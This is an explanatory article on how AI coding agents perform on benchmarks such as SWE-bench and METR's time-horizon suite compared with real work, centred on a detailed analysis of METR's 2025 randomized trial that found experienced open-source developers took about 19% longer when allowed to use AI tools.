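# Field trials of AI agents: how benchmark scores compare with real work

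## Benchmark scores and field trials

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Researchers mostly measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. Field trials measure the same systems on work that somebody wanted done anyway. The benchmark-to-practice gap is the difference between an agent's benchmark score and its performance on the corresponding real work, and it is often wide. Much of the evidence about this gap concerns programming, where a computer can check many of the answers.

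### SWE-bench and its audits

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, which stores the files and the history of every change. Someone who finds a bug or wants a new feature describes it in an issue. A contributor responds with a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review before merging.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, turned this routine into a test for AI. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub. They selected the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, the small programs that run the code and check its behaviour. They ran those tests before and after the human fix and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

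In each task, the model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to edit the code without seeing the tests that will grade it. The grader then runs tests that failed before the fix and should now pass, along with tests that already passed and should still pass, to check that the edit hasn't broken something else. The score, called the pass rate, is the percentage of tasks on which every test passes. The best model in the original paper, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of tasks.

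Some of the original issues were too vague to solve, and some tests rejected correct fixes, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems and published 500 sound ones as SWE-bench Verified. Developers also began to turn models into agents by putting them in scaffolds, software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. Claude 2 had written its fix in one go, from files that a search program picked out, whereas an agent in a scaffold can open files, run commands, look at the output and try again. The scaffold affects the score a good deal. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, the research institute Epoch AI's page about its own runs, an upgrade of scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026 raised models' results significantly.

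By that month the top score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, as OpenAI reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). In the same post OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting the benchmark. At least six experienced engineers had reviewed each of the 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one case the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the issue, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Other tests check for features that were not requested in the issue.

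That makes about 82 bad problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If the rest are sound, 80.9% is close to the most that a system could score without prior knowledge of the tasks. But OpenAI also found signs that models had such knowledge. Its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that it had judged almost impossible, and every frontier model it tested could reproduce the human fix or specific wording from the problem for certain tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this when given only a task's ID. Flawed tests lower scores while remembered answers raise them, so it's hard to know whether 80.9% is too high or too low. OpenAI competes on these rankings and has a stake in how people read them, but Epoch AI, which had earlier judged the error rate relatively low, now also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

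OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI reported that frontier models had gone from 23.3% to 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks in eight months, and estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If that estimate is right, a model that scores 80% must be passing at least about a third of the broken tasks. This is probably partly because some of the tests accept incomplete fixes.

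### Time horizons

A pass rate depends on how hard the tasks are. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tries to put results on a common scale by measuring tasks in human time. It pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks in its suite, records how long they take, and has each agent attempt the same tasks. It then fits a logistic curve to the agent's results. If a task takes a human time t, the predicted chance of success is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k), which is near 1 for short tasks and near 0 for long ones; k sets how steeply it falls. The 50% time horizon is h, the human time at which the predicted chance of success is one half. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run unattended. The human times are those of capable newcomers, such as new hires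 or freelancers, and someone who knows the project would often need less.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time-horizon measure, put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours". By then the suite had few tasks hard enough to test such a model, with only 5 of its 228 that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report in The Decoder.

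On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays figures from The Information. Models did much worse where the work called for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage.

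The same proportional gain is also harder to achieve at some points on this scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

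### Why a score may not carry over to work

Even an error-free benchmark could be misleading about real work because of which tasks it includes, what its grader checks, and whose time it counts.

Benchmark designers need tasks that a machine can set up and grade. SWE-bench kept under 3% of the pull requests it started from, and it excluded any work without a test that fails until the work is done, such as deciding what to build. The issue and the code contain everything the agent needs, whereas real work also draws on earlier conversations and on knowledge that nobody has written down. METR itself lists differences between its tasks and real ones, including that no task involves dealing with other agents and that very few penalize mistakes. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* bases much of its criticism on that list. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that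 in real workplaces the goal may change along the way.

Companies' records of their own work give some idea of how benchmark results compare with real work. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of its internal research tasks of two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. By comparison, models succeed about half the time on METR tasks that take a person roughly a full week. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay on Ramez Naam's website, compares the longest tasks that AI can complete with 80% success. It puts this length at about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

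Some of this difference comes from whose working time is measured. METR times newcomers, and according to the essay a specialist may be up to ten times as fast. A factor of ten would cover most of the difference at 50% success, but would leave a factor of three or four at 80%. That remainder is uncertain, because the OpenAI figure at 80% includes the essay's own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and the benchmark figure is an extrapolation.

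Grading is another problem, because tests only check whether code behaves correctly in the cases someone thought to include. Maintainers also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions, since other people will have to work with it. METR (2026) asked maintainers to review agents' fixes that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after METR adjusted for how often they reject human fixes. The agents couldn't revise their work in response to comments, as a human contributor would, so the finding is more about how to interpret the score than about what the agents could do. Similarly, a logo or an architectural drawing can meet every item on a checklist and still look amateurish.

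Benchmarks also don't record the time of the person using the agent. Suppose a task takes a programmer 60 minutes by hand and an agent solves it half the time. If writing the instructions, waiting and checking the result take 35 minutes, the programmer spends on average those 35 minutes plus half of 60, or 65 minutes, which is five minutes more than without the agent. If that overhead were only 10 minutes, the same agent would save 20 minutes, but its benchmark score would be the same. An expert who could do the task by hand in 30 minutes would lose time in the first case and save only five minutes in the second.

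### Two ways to measure the gap directly

In one kind of randomized controlled trial, researchers decide by chance whether a person may use AI and measure how long the work takes. The best-known study of this kind, METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), found that tasks took 19% more time when developers could use AI. If developers chose for themselves, they would use AI on the tasks that suit it, and a comparison of tasks done with and without AI would mix up the effect of the tool with the kind of task. Assigning each task at random makes the two groups of tasks alike on average, including in ways that nobody has thought to measure.

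A trial's findings also depend on its outcome measure, the quantity it compares between conditions. Becker and colleagues measured the time taken to finish each task, and fixed the list of tasks before randomly assigning them to conditions. Counts of pull requests or lines of code are easier to collect, but AI can raise them without more work getting done, for instance by making code wordier.

The other design gives an agent a whole job that a client once paid a professional to do, and tests whether a client would accept the result. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, mostly from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, product design and data analysis. Each includes the original brief, the input files and the finished files that the professional delivered. People compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the automation rate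 is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's version at least as good and acceptable to a reasonable client. In the first results, from 2025, the best agent reached 2.5%. The index is in a sense another benchmark, because it scores agents on a fixed set of tasks, but the jobs and the standard come from a market. It doesn't need random assignment, because every agent can attempt every project. It also doesn't estimate how much time a professional would save by using the agent for help.

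Both kinds of study rest on small samples, so luck affects the results. Researchers express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range around the estimate. A method that produces 95% intervals will capture the true value in 95% of studies, if its assumptions hold. For example, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee points out that, with such a wide interval, the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artifact. If the interval in a trial of AI tools includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect on completion time.

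A narrow interval doesn't show whether a result holds for other people, tasks and tools, which researchers call external validity. Randomization doesn't show this either, because it only involves the people and tasks already in the study. Becker and colleagues studied 16 developers on large, mature projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. They note that AI may be useful in other settings and that later models may speed up even these developers. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required interaction with people, which is a large part of many jobs. The developers in the 2025 trial mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so only newer trials can show how far their results apply to an agent of late 2026.

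## The 2025 METR trial: design and result

Joel Becker, Nate Rush, Beth Barnes and David Rein of METR published their trial of AI coding tools in July 2025, using data from February to June. They had sixteen programmers complete 246 real tasks on software they already helped maintain, and randomly chose for each task whether the programmers could use AI.

### Developers, projects and tools

All the projects were open source, so anyone could read the code and propose changes. Becker and colleagues looked for participants through their professional networks, programming forums on Reddit, and the GitHub profiles of regular contributors to popular repositories. Fifty-one developers filled in a first survey, and the researchers chose about 20 who knew their repository well and had time to take part. Several left early for reasons unrelated to the trial. The researchers also stopped collecting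 work from three people, two because their repository paused development and one because of widespread cheating in the first set of tasks. The results exclude all three.

The 16 who remained were typically software engineers with over a decade of experience. On average, they had worked on their repository for five years, or 59% of its lifetime, and had made 1,500 commits (saved sets of changes) to it. The 14 repositories included scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, and GHC, a compiler for the Haskell programming language. The average repository had 1.1 million lines of code, 710 contributors and 23,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects that interest them.

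A few very large or popular repositories raise these averages. The JavaScript library stdlib has about 8 million lines, and without it the average line count would be roughly half as large. Most of the repositories still have hundreds of thousands of lines. The median repository has only about 6,000 stars. The most popular one, Hugging Face's transformers library with 147,000 stars, contributed just two of the 246 tasks.

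Developers earned $150 an hour for work they wanted to do anyway. The researchers considered paying bonuses for finished tasks, but feared that developers would then split their work into smaller pieces or lower their standards. With hourly pay, developers don't lose money by working slowly. But the rate was the same with and without AI, so it's hard to see why hourly pay would lengthen only the AI-allowed tasks.

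The main tool was Cursor Pro, the paid version of a code editor with a built-in chat window and an agent that can search files, edit them and run commands. Each developer had a 30-minute introductory call that included practice prompting the agent and accepting and undoing its changes. Almost all (93%) had used language models before, but only 44% had used Cursor. They could also use other AI tools. In 44 usable screen recordings of tasks where AI was allowed, developers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its "thinking" mode on 25% of the tasks, the same model in its ordinary mode on 34%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 23%.

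### One issue from list to merge

One task was to fix a bug in a part of stdlib that splits text into sentences. Given "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", the program counted each extra exclamation mark as a separate sentence.

Each developer first made a list of issues for the trial. Each entry had a short description, a label such as "bug fix" or "new feature", and, in the later part of the trial, ratings of how familiar the developer was with that kind of task. The researchers asked each developer for at least 10 issues and 20 to 40 hours of work, and wanted issues of two hours or less where possible. About half the issues did not come from a repository's public list, but all were changes the developers wanted to make, and all went through the project's usual review.

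The developer then forecast that the sentence bug would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. A simulated coin flip made the issue AI-disallowed, which ruled out all generative AI, including language-model autocomplete. The developer could still use ordinary web search, even though some search engines use AI internally. If the coin had landed the other way, the developer could have used any AI tool, or none.

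The developer then did the work while recording the screen, and opened a pull request for review. For each issue, developers reported how long they took to get the pull request ready for review and how long they spent on changes afterwards. They counted only active work, not time spent waiting for a reviewer. The sentence bug took 24 minutes before review and none after it, compared with a forecast of one hour. The average task in the trial took two hours.

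The measured time therefore covers all work until the change was good enough to merge, including the tidying and documentation that SWE-bench's tests don't check.

### Why the researchers fixed the tasks first

Developers listed their issues before random assignment, so they could not choose tasks to suit the condition. Fixing the list first also meant that an issue needing several pull requests still counted as one, and its time was the total for all of them.

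Developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so its outcome can't have influenced the forecasts. The researchers could therefore use them as a measure of difficulty that was independent of the treatment.

A short issue description doesn't determine how thorough a fix should be, so a developer with AI might do more than the issue required. Developers also chose the order of their issues and sometimes had several open at once. The computer scientist Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, objects that the trial violates the "stable unit treatment value assumption". Here, the assumption is that the time for one issue depends only on that issue's own assignment and not on what happened with the others. But someone who spends a morning in one part of the code will probably be quicker there in the afternoon, whether or not AI is allowed on the second issue.

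He is right that the assumption can't hold exactly. But such spillovers would make AI look slow only if they lengthened the AI-allowed tasks in particular, for instance if developers did the AI-disallowed ones first while they were fresh. Nobody told the researchers they had done this, but the researchers don't rule it out because they couldn't see each person's whole working day.

### From hours to a percentage

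Becker and colleagues define the effect S as a change in completion time:

S = (expected time with AI allowed) / (expected time with AI disallowed) − 1

If tasks take equally long in both conditions, S is zero. If they take half as long with AI allowed, the ratio is 0.5, a 50% reduction in time. The paper calls these changes in time "speedup" and "slowdown", although strictly those words refer to rates. Someone who needs 19% more time for each task completes about 16% fewer tasks per hour.

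S also measures the effect of allowing AI, not of using it. A task assigned to the AI-allowed group stays in that group even if the developer did it entirely by hand, because counting only the tasks on which developers chose to use AI would undo the randomization.

The simplest way to estimate S is to divide one average time by the other. But the tasks ranged from minutes to hours, and in a trial of this size several long ones can land in the same condition by luck. The researchers therefore adjusted for difficulty with a regression. For each issue, let T be the actual time, F the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and A a marker that is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not. The model is

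log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

Here α sets the baseline, δ describes how actual times rise with the forecasts, and ε is the variation not captured by the other terms. Adding β to log T multiplies T by e^β, so the effect is S = e^β − 1.

A made-up example with four issues shows what the adjustment does. The two AI-disallowed issues have forecasts of 30 and 90 minutes and take exactly that long, an average of 60 minutes. The two AI-allowed issues have forecasts of 60 and 90 minutes but take 72 and 108, an average of 90. Dividing the averages gives 1.5, or 50% more time with AI allowed. But the AI-allowed issues are bigger, and each takes only 1.2 times its forecast. The regression fits these numbers perfectly with α = 0, δ = 1 and β = 0.182. Since e^0.182 is 1.2, the adjusted estimate is 20% more time. Real times don't fit the formula exactly, so the researchers used the values of α, β and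 δ that minimize the sum of squared errors.

### The result: 34% raw, 19% adjusted

Developers completed 136 AI-allowed and 110 AI-disallowed issues. Random assignment with equal odds would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten. The AI-allowed issues took 34% more time in the raw averages. The regression estimate is 19% more time (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR (2026) gives the same figures and has made the dataset public.

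Becker and colleagues attribute the difference between 34% and 19% to the difficulty of the issues. Before the coin flips, developers had forecast that the issues later assigned to allow AI would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. A difference this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.28), but it still affects the raw comparison.

The difference in forecasts doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, however. Forecasts for the AI-allowed issues were about 9% longer, and correcting the raw ratio for that alone would still leave about 22% more time. The rest probably comes from the use of logarithms. On a log scale, the difference between five and ten hours counts the same as the difference between five and ten minutes, so a few very long tasks affect the result less than they would affect an average.

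The 19% figure therefore describes the change for a typical task well, but it equals the change in average time only if the leftover errors have the same distribution in both conditions. If AI occasionally caused tasks to run far over the forecast, the errors would be more spread out with AI allowed, and the average would rise by more than 19%. The adjustment does at least make the surprising slowdown smaller rather than larger.

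The interval comes from the same regression. The 19% estimate corresponds to a β of about 0.174, and the published interval implies a standard error of about 0.08. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range for β from 0.017 to 0.331, which converts to between 2% and 39% more time.

The lower end of the interval is close enough to zero that the way it is calculated matters. The main calculation treats the issues as independent evidence, although many come from the same developer. When the researchers grouped standard errors by developer to account for this, the interval hardly changed. They also tried a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples developers, and issues within developers, and recomputes the estimate each time. This gave a somewhat wider interval, and only a little widening is needed to reach zero. The narrower intervals are reasonable if the question is about these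 16 developers, who weren't chosen at random. The bootstrap also accounts for uncertainty about which developers happened to take part.

A trial with this standard error could also easily miss a modest effect, because an estimate has to reach about 17% more time before its interval excludes zero. If the true effect were 10% more time, most trials like this one would show no clear effect, and any that showed a clear slowdown would overstate it. So the data are stronger evidence of a slowdown in this group than of the specific 19% figure.

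METR (2025) seems to have taken a similar view. In describing how it presented the results, it noted that the interval comes close to zero. It also considered a chart title about developers overestimating the speedup, because the evidence for that was stronger.

When the times in each condition are sorted from shortest to longest, the AI-allowed times are longer at nearly every point, so the slowdown does not come from just a handful of extreme tasks. In separate estimates for each developer, 75% took longer when AI was allowed. Those estimates are very rough, because one developer completed 28 issues and another only two.

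### Robustness checks

Becker and colleagues repeated the analysis in many ways to see whether the slowdown depended on one of their choices. The estimates they put numbers on include these:

| Version of the analysis | Time with AI allowed |
| --- | --- |
| Main regression | 19% more |
| Ratio of raw averages | 34% more |
| Without 25 early issues that had a different random assignment | 20% more |
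| Extreme assumptions about missing review times | 14% and 23% more |
| Only developers who finished all their AI-disallowed issues | 42% more |
| Only developers who finished all their AI-allowed issues | 21% more |
| Only developers who finished all their issues | 21% more |
| Issues with recordings, self-reported time | 24% more |
| The same issues, length of recording | 25% more |

**Alternative estimators.** Besides the ratio of raw averages, the researchers ran three other regressions. One leaves out the forecasts, another uses the forecast with AI instead of the one without, and a third allows each developer a different baseline speed. They report that all of them give similar results, so the slowdown does not appear in only one formula.

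**Review times.** At the end of the trial, 27 issues had not been reviewed, so the researchers estimated the remaining work on each from the average for its condition, which was 15 minutes for AI-allowed issues and 9 minutes for AI-disallowed issues. They also tested two extreme scenarios, in which every unreviewed issue in one condition needed another hour and those in the other needed none. The slowdown remained in both scenarios, and an error that large is very unlikely because the actual averages are much shorter.

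Developers had promised to finish every issue after the coin flips, but three of them left a total of seven AI-disallowed issues unfinished, and four left a total of six AI-allowed ones. If developers skipped the hardest issues when they couldn't use AI, the remaining AI-disallowed issues would be too easy, and AI would look slow by comparison. That doesn't appear to explain the slowdown, because the estimate rises from 19% to 42% when the three developers with unfinished AI-disallowed issues are left out. But this increase also shows how much the size of the estimate depends on a few individuals.

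Developers also deliberately dropped 24 issues. Eleven proved too hard, five no longer mattered, and three had already been done by somebody else. The 11 hard issues are a slight concern, because a task may be too hard without AI but manageable with it. The researchers asked the developers about these decisions, read through the issues and found no connection with the assigned condition. That is reassuring, but it is a judgment by people who knew the study's design, and there is no number to check it against.

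In the 54 labelled recordings of AI-disallowed work, the researchers found three cases in which a developer used AI anyway, at least one of them apparently by accident. Developers did not prompt an AI model in about 16% of the labelled AI-allowed recordings, although they had AI autocomplete on for the vast majority of AI-allowed issues. Both behaviours make the two conditions more alike, so they should normally pull the estimate towards zero and are unlikely to create a slowdown. However, the labellers started with the shorter recordings, so the rates may differ for long tasks.

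Developers reported their own times and knew which condition each task was in, so biased memory or careless notes could have distorted the reports. Recordings of the same work provide an independent measure, and the two results are almost identical, at 25% and 24% more time.

Together, the checks make it unlikely that a mistake in the timekeeping or the formula explains the result. They can't rule out an unlucky random assignment, because every row of the table uses the same 246 issues. Developers' forecasts correlate with the actual times at only about 0.6, so they miss a lot of what makes a task long. If the AI-allowed issues were harder in ways the developers hadn't foreseen, all the estimates would be too high. The confidence interval is supposed to account for this kind of luck, and only testing new tasks could reduce it.

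### How far the result applies

Becker and colleagues don't claim that their developers or repositories represent most software work. They think AI could greatly speed up work on small new projects or in code that the developer doesn't know. Their developers' long familiarity with large projects is among the likely reasons for the slowdown. They also don't claim that AI was useless to these developers on every task, or that someone with much more practice using it would also lose time.

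The tasks were also a selection from the developers' work. Participants said their issues were smaller than usual because of the two-hour guideline, and the trial left out other maintenance work, such as reviewing other people's code and discussing designs. It isn't obvious which way this affects the result, since short, well-defined tasks are easier for both AI models and experts.

*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* re-analyses the trial to estimate how much the effect might vary if other researchers ran similar trials with other developers. It bases the estimate on the variation seen in collections of medical and economic trials. If trials of AI tools vary as much as those do, a repeat could find that developers using AI take anything from 55% less time to 193% more, even with no progress in AI. The estimated probability that the average effect across such trials is a slowdown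 is 66% to 79%, depending on the assumptions.

A single trial can't show how much results vary between trials, so this wide range comes almost entirely from the borrowed medical data. The effects of coding tools may well be more or less consistent than those of medical treatments. But the usual interval of 2% to 39% effectively assumes that the effect doesn't vary between trials at all, which is hard to believe of a result from 16 people.

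The result also reflects the AI models of early 2025. Developers worked on most of the issues in February and March, before the release of models such as Claude 4 Opus. METR now thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it considers the data from its repeat of the trial too unreliable to estimate how much more.

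## Why AI tools slowed those developers down

The developers took longer when they were allowed to use AI, even though they could ignore it and so, in principle, should have done no worse than without it. To find out why, Becker and colleagues studied screen recordings, interviewed the participants and compared the slowdown across groups of issues. They found evidence that five of the 21 factors they considered contributed to the slowdown.

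### Where the time went

The researchers paid people to watch 128 recordings of developers at work, totaling 143 hours, or 29% of all the time developers spent on their issues. These viewers could program and had used Cursor's agent. They noted what the developer was doing, to within about ten seconds, using 27 labels such as reading documentation, writing a prompt or running tests, which the researchers then grouped into eight broader activities. The researchers excluded recordings that showed cheating, were broken for more than a tenth of their length, or differed in length by more than 20% from the time the developer had reported. That left 74 recordings (84 hours), 44 of them from issues where AI was allowed.

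With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and reading or searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for AI output and reviewing it. They were also idle somewhat more often. Waiting took about 4% of the time on AI-allowed issues, and reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9%. The average recording lasts 68 minutes, so developers spent roughly three minutes per issue waiting and six reviewing and cleaning up.

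Those small shares matter because the slowdown is also small. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, waiting and reviewing account for about 15 of the 119 minutes. Prompting and the extra idle time add to that. To save time overall, AI has to reduce coding and searching time by more than the total of these additions.

Newman (2025), in *Not So Fast*, points out that comparing the shares of time spent on each activity overstates the time saved, because issues took longer when AI was allowed and the same share of a longer task is more minutes. After adjusting for this, he finds that developers spent about as long on testing and debugging in both conditions. When AI was allowed, they still saved some time on coding and research, but less than the shares suggest, and they were idle for considerably longer.

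The idle time may come from waiting for the AI to finish. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant describes opening social media while a prompt runs and staying there long after it has finished, though he says he was more disciplined during the trial. Another developer told the researchers that he went on Twitter during waits, while a third said he never waited more than about 20 seconds.

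The labelled recordings are, on average, little more than half as long as the average task because the labellers started with the shorter ones. According to Newman, many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns are also missing from them. The recordings are therefore better evidence about ordinary AI-allowed tasks than about those that went badly wrong. One developer reported losing at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before he deleted all the changes and wrote the code himself. A few episodes like that could add as much to the slowdown as routine waiting and reviewing.

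### The five likely causes

Becker and colleagues sorted their 21 factors by how well the evidence supports each one:

| Contribution to the slowdown | Factors |
| --- | --- |
| Likely (5) | Over-optimism about AI; familiarity with the repository; its size and complexity; unreliable AI output; unwritten knowledge about the project |
| Unclear (10) | Overuse of AI because of the experiment; unrepresentative tasks; larger scope with AI; order of the tasks; biased recruitment; preferring ease to speed; poor first versions of pull requests; unskilled use of AI; waiting for output; not getting the best out of the models |
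| Unlikely (6) | Unfamiliar code editor; cheating or too little use of AI; unfinished issues; choice of outcome measure; choice of statistical method; outdated models |

The researchers call this evidence speculative and warn that the trial is too small to compare subsets of issues reliably. The standard error of the main estimate is about 0.08 on the log scale. By a rough calculation, if the issues were split into two equal groups, the standard error of the difference between them would be about twice that, or 0.16. The difference would be statistically clear only if, for example, one group showed no change and the other took at least 37% more time. Even if there were no real differences, about one in 20 such comparisons would look statistically clear by chance.

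**Over-optimism** could explain why developers kept using a tool that slowed them down. Even after the trial, they believed that AI had reduced their completion times by 20%. But over-optimism can't cause a slowdown unless something else makes work with AI slower. Developers may also have kept using AI because it made their work easier. Some said that working with it took less effort, although one noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, and Becker and colleagues doubt that so many would have done so only because they misjudged their speed.

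**Familiarity with the repository** has the best statistical support of the five, but that support is only moderate. For issues in the second half of the trial, developers rated their experience with that type of task from 1 to 5 and their need for reference material from 1 to 3. The slowdown was larger on issues where they had more experience and where they needed less reference material. Only half the issues have ratings, so a difference between two groups of issues would have to be even larger than in the calculation above to be clear, roughly no change in one group and 56% more time in the other.

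The developers' comments fit this pattern. One was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change to a repository) for the first time, and thought the job would have taken him three hours longer without AI. Another said there was no way the agent could do better than him on a very specialized part of the code that he maintained himself. On such a task, prompting the AI and checking its work can easily take more time than it saves an expert.

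The trial's evidence on **size and complexity** consists mostly of developers' comments. One developer felt that his change was too big for the AI, which "introduced as many errors as it fixed" and altered unrelated code that he then had to find and restore. Another blamed the length of a file when the tool started editing random parts of it. Becker and colleagues also note that earlier trials with positive results used small, new projects. However, the programmers in those trials also lacked years of experience with the code, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of familiarity.

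**Unreliable output** is the factor with the most quantitative evidence. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, not counting three people who used their own subscriptions. Newman, who had early access to the study, gives 39% and notes that the figure includes autocomplete. This makes it hard to interpret, because an autocomplete suggestion takes only a moment to reject, while an agent's rejected attempt at a whole feature can waste many minutes.

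The exit survey is more informative about how much work the accepted code required. Three quarters of developers said they read every line, 56% said they often had to make major changes, and all said they made some changes. Rush, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that most participants spent a lot of time cleaning up even useful output to fit their project. In preliminary tests, agents working alone on issues from some of the same repositories often got the core function right but left out tests or documentation.

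Developers had to do some of that cleanup because the AI lacked their **unwritten knowledge**. They said that it acted like a new contributor and put changes in the wrong place. In one case, the AI lacked the information that a particular line had to stay so that the software would still work with older data. The developer knew this because he knew the data, but he found such things very hard to explain in a prompt. The evidence is again only what developers said, but the explanation is easy to believe because the information wasn't in the code.

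The effects of familiarity, project size and unwritten knowledge are hard to separate. The three tend to occur together in old, large projects with long-serving maintainers, and almost everyone in the trial was such a maintainer. The trial therefore gives much better evidence that AI slowed people down in this kind of setting than about which feature was responsible.

### Objections and replies

**Too little practice.** Fewer than half the developers had used Cursor before. The software engineer Simon Willison suspects that the trial mainly shows a steep learning curve, which slows people down while they learn. He points to the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who was faster with AI. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* reports that this developer was 38% faster, which means taking about 28% less time, but cautions against generalizing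 from one person.

A later correction removes most of the support for this argument. After the paper appeared online, a second developer told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. He took longer with AI, and including his issues changes the estimate for developers with more than 50 hours of Cursor use from roughly 25% less time with AI to roughly no change.

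Other checks count against the idea that the developers slowed down just because they were new to Cursor. Those who had used it before the trial slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours of use. The slowdown also stayed similar when the researchers dropped up to each developer's first eight AI-allowed issues. That last check is limited, because dropping eight leaves only 29 AI-allowed issues, from nine developers.

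So a few more days of practice probably wouldn't have helped much, but we can't learn from this trial whether hundreds of hours would. That would be hard to learn even from a larger group of heavy users. If their skills without AI had faded, part of their apparent gain from AI would come from having become slower without it.

The way everyone used the tools may also have limited their benefit. Cursor normally has a model write at most a few thousand tokens (word fragments) per request. Running many attempts at once and having another model pick the best would be more expensive but might help more. Nobody in the trial did this, so the trial can't rule out this explanation, although earlier studies found time savings without such methods.

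The developers knew they were taking part in a study of AI, and several said this sometimes led them to use it when it wasn't productive. According to Newman, developers who described themselves as "using AI as normal" account for only 70 of the 246 issues. The rest come from developers who were experimenting with AI (119) or using it as much as possible (57). The normal users had a smaller slowdown, but they still didn't save time. An estimate from 70 issues can easily be off by 30% in either direction, so I would not read much into the exact ranking of the groups. Overuse may well have made the slowdown larger, and there is too little data to rule out that it caused most of it.

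Developers may also have tried especially hard on tasks where AI was not allowed, to beat the AI. Newman argues that this effect should have faded as the novelty wore off, and he reports no sign that it did.

Developers may have used AI to do a more thorough job, in which case some of the extra time would have gone into useful work. For each hour an issue was forecast to take without AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code when AI was allowed. If all those lines were useful, developers needed about 19% less time per line with AI, which could in principle turn the slowdown into a speedup.

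The 47% figure may be misleading. A difference that large could arise by chance (p = 0.16), and a single automatically generated file can add a huge number of lines. AI code may also be longer without doing more. The researchers told Newman that the changes they read differed little in kind, apart from a slight tendency towards more tests and comments.

Developers who said AI had expanded the scope of their issues slowed down less than those who said it hadn't. Newman considers this perhaps the strongest evidence that scope wasn't the cause. I find it less convincing, because the two groups were small and differed in other ways, and people may not notice that they are doing more. METR says that some developers in its later repeat of the trial reported differences in code quality, documentation or tests between work done with and without AI. The evidence suggests that extra scope doesn't explain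 the whole slowdown, but it could explain part of it.

**The choice of tasks.** The two-hour guideline affected which tasks developers submitted, though its effect on the result is unclear. Developers may also have held back the tasks on which AI would have helped them most. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant says he did this for two reasons. He didn't want to risk having to do important or daunting tasks without AI, and large, open-ended new projects were hard to write down as neat issues. Random assignment can't correct for tasks that never entered the trial, so AI could have slowed developers down on the submitted tasks and still saved them time on the rest of their work. Nobody knows how common such omissions were in 2025.

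**Hourly pay.** If the equal hourly rate lengthened only the AI-allowed tasks, it most likely did so through idle time, since developers lose no pay when they drift off while an agent runs. They were told to exclude such breaks from their reported times, but the trial had no group with a different pay scheme, so it can't test this directly.

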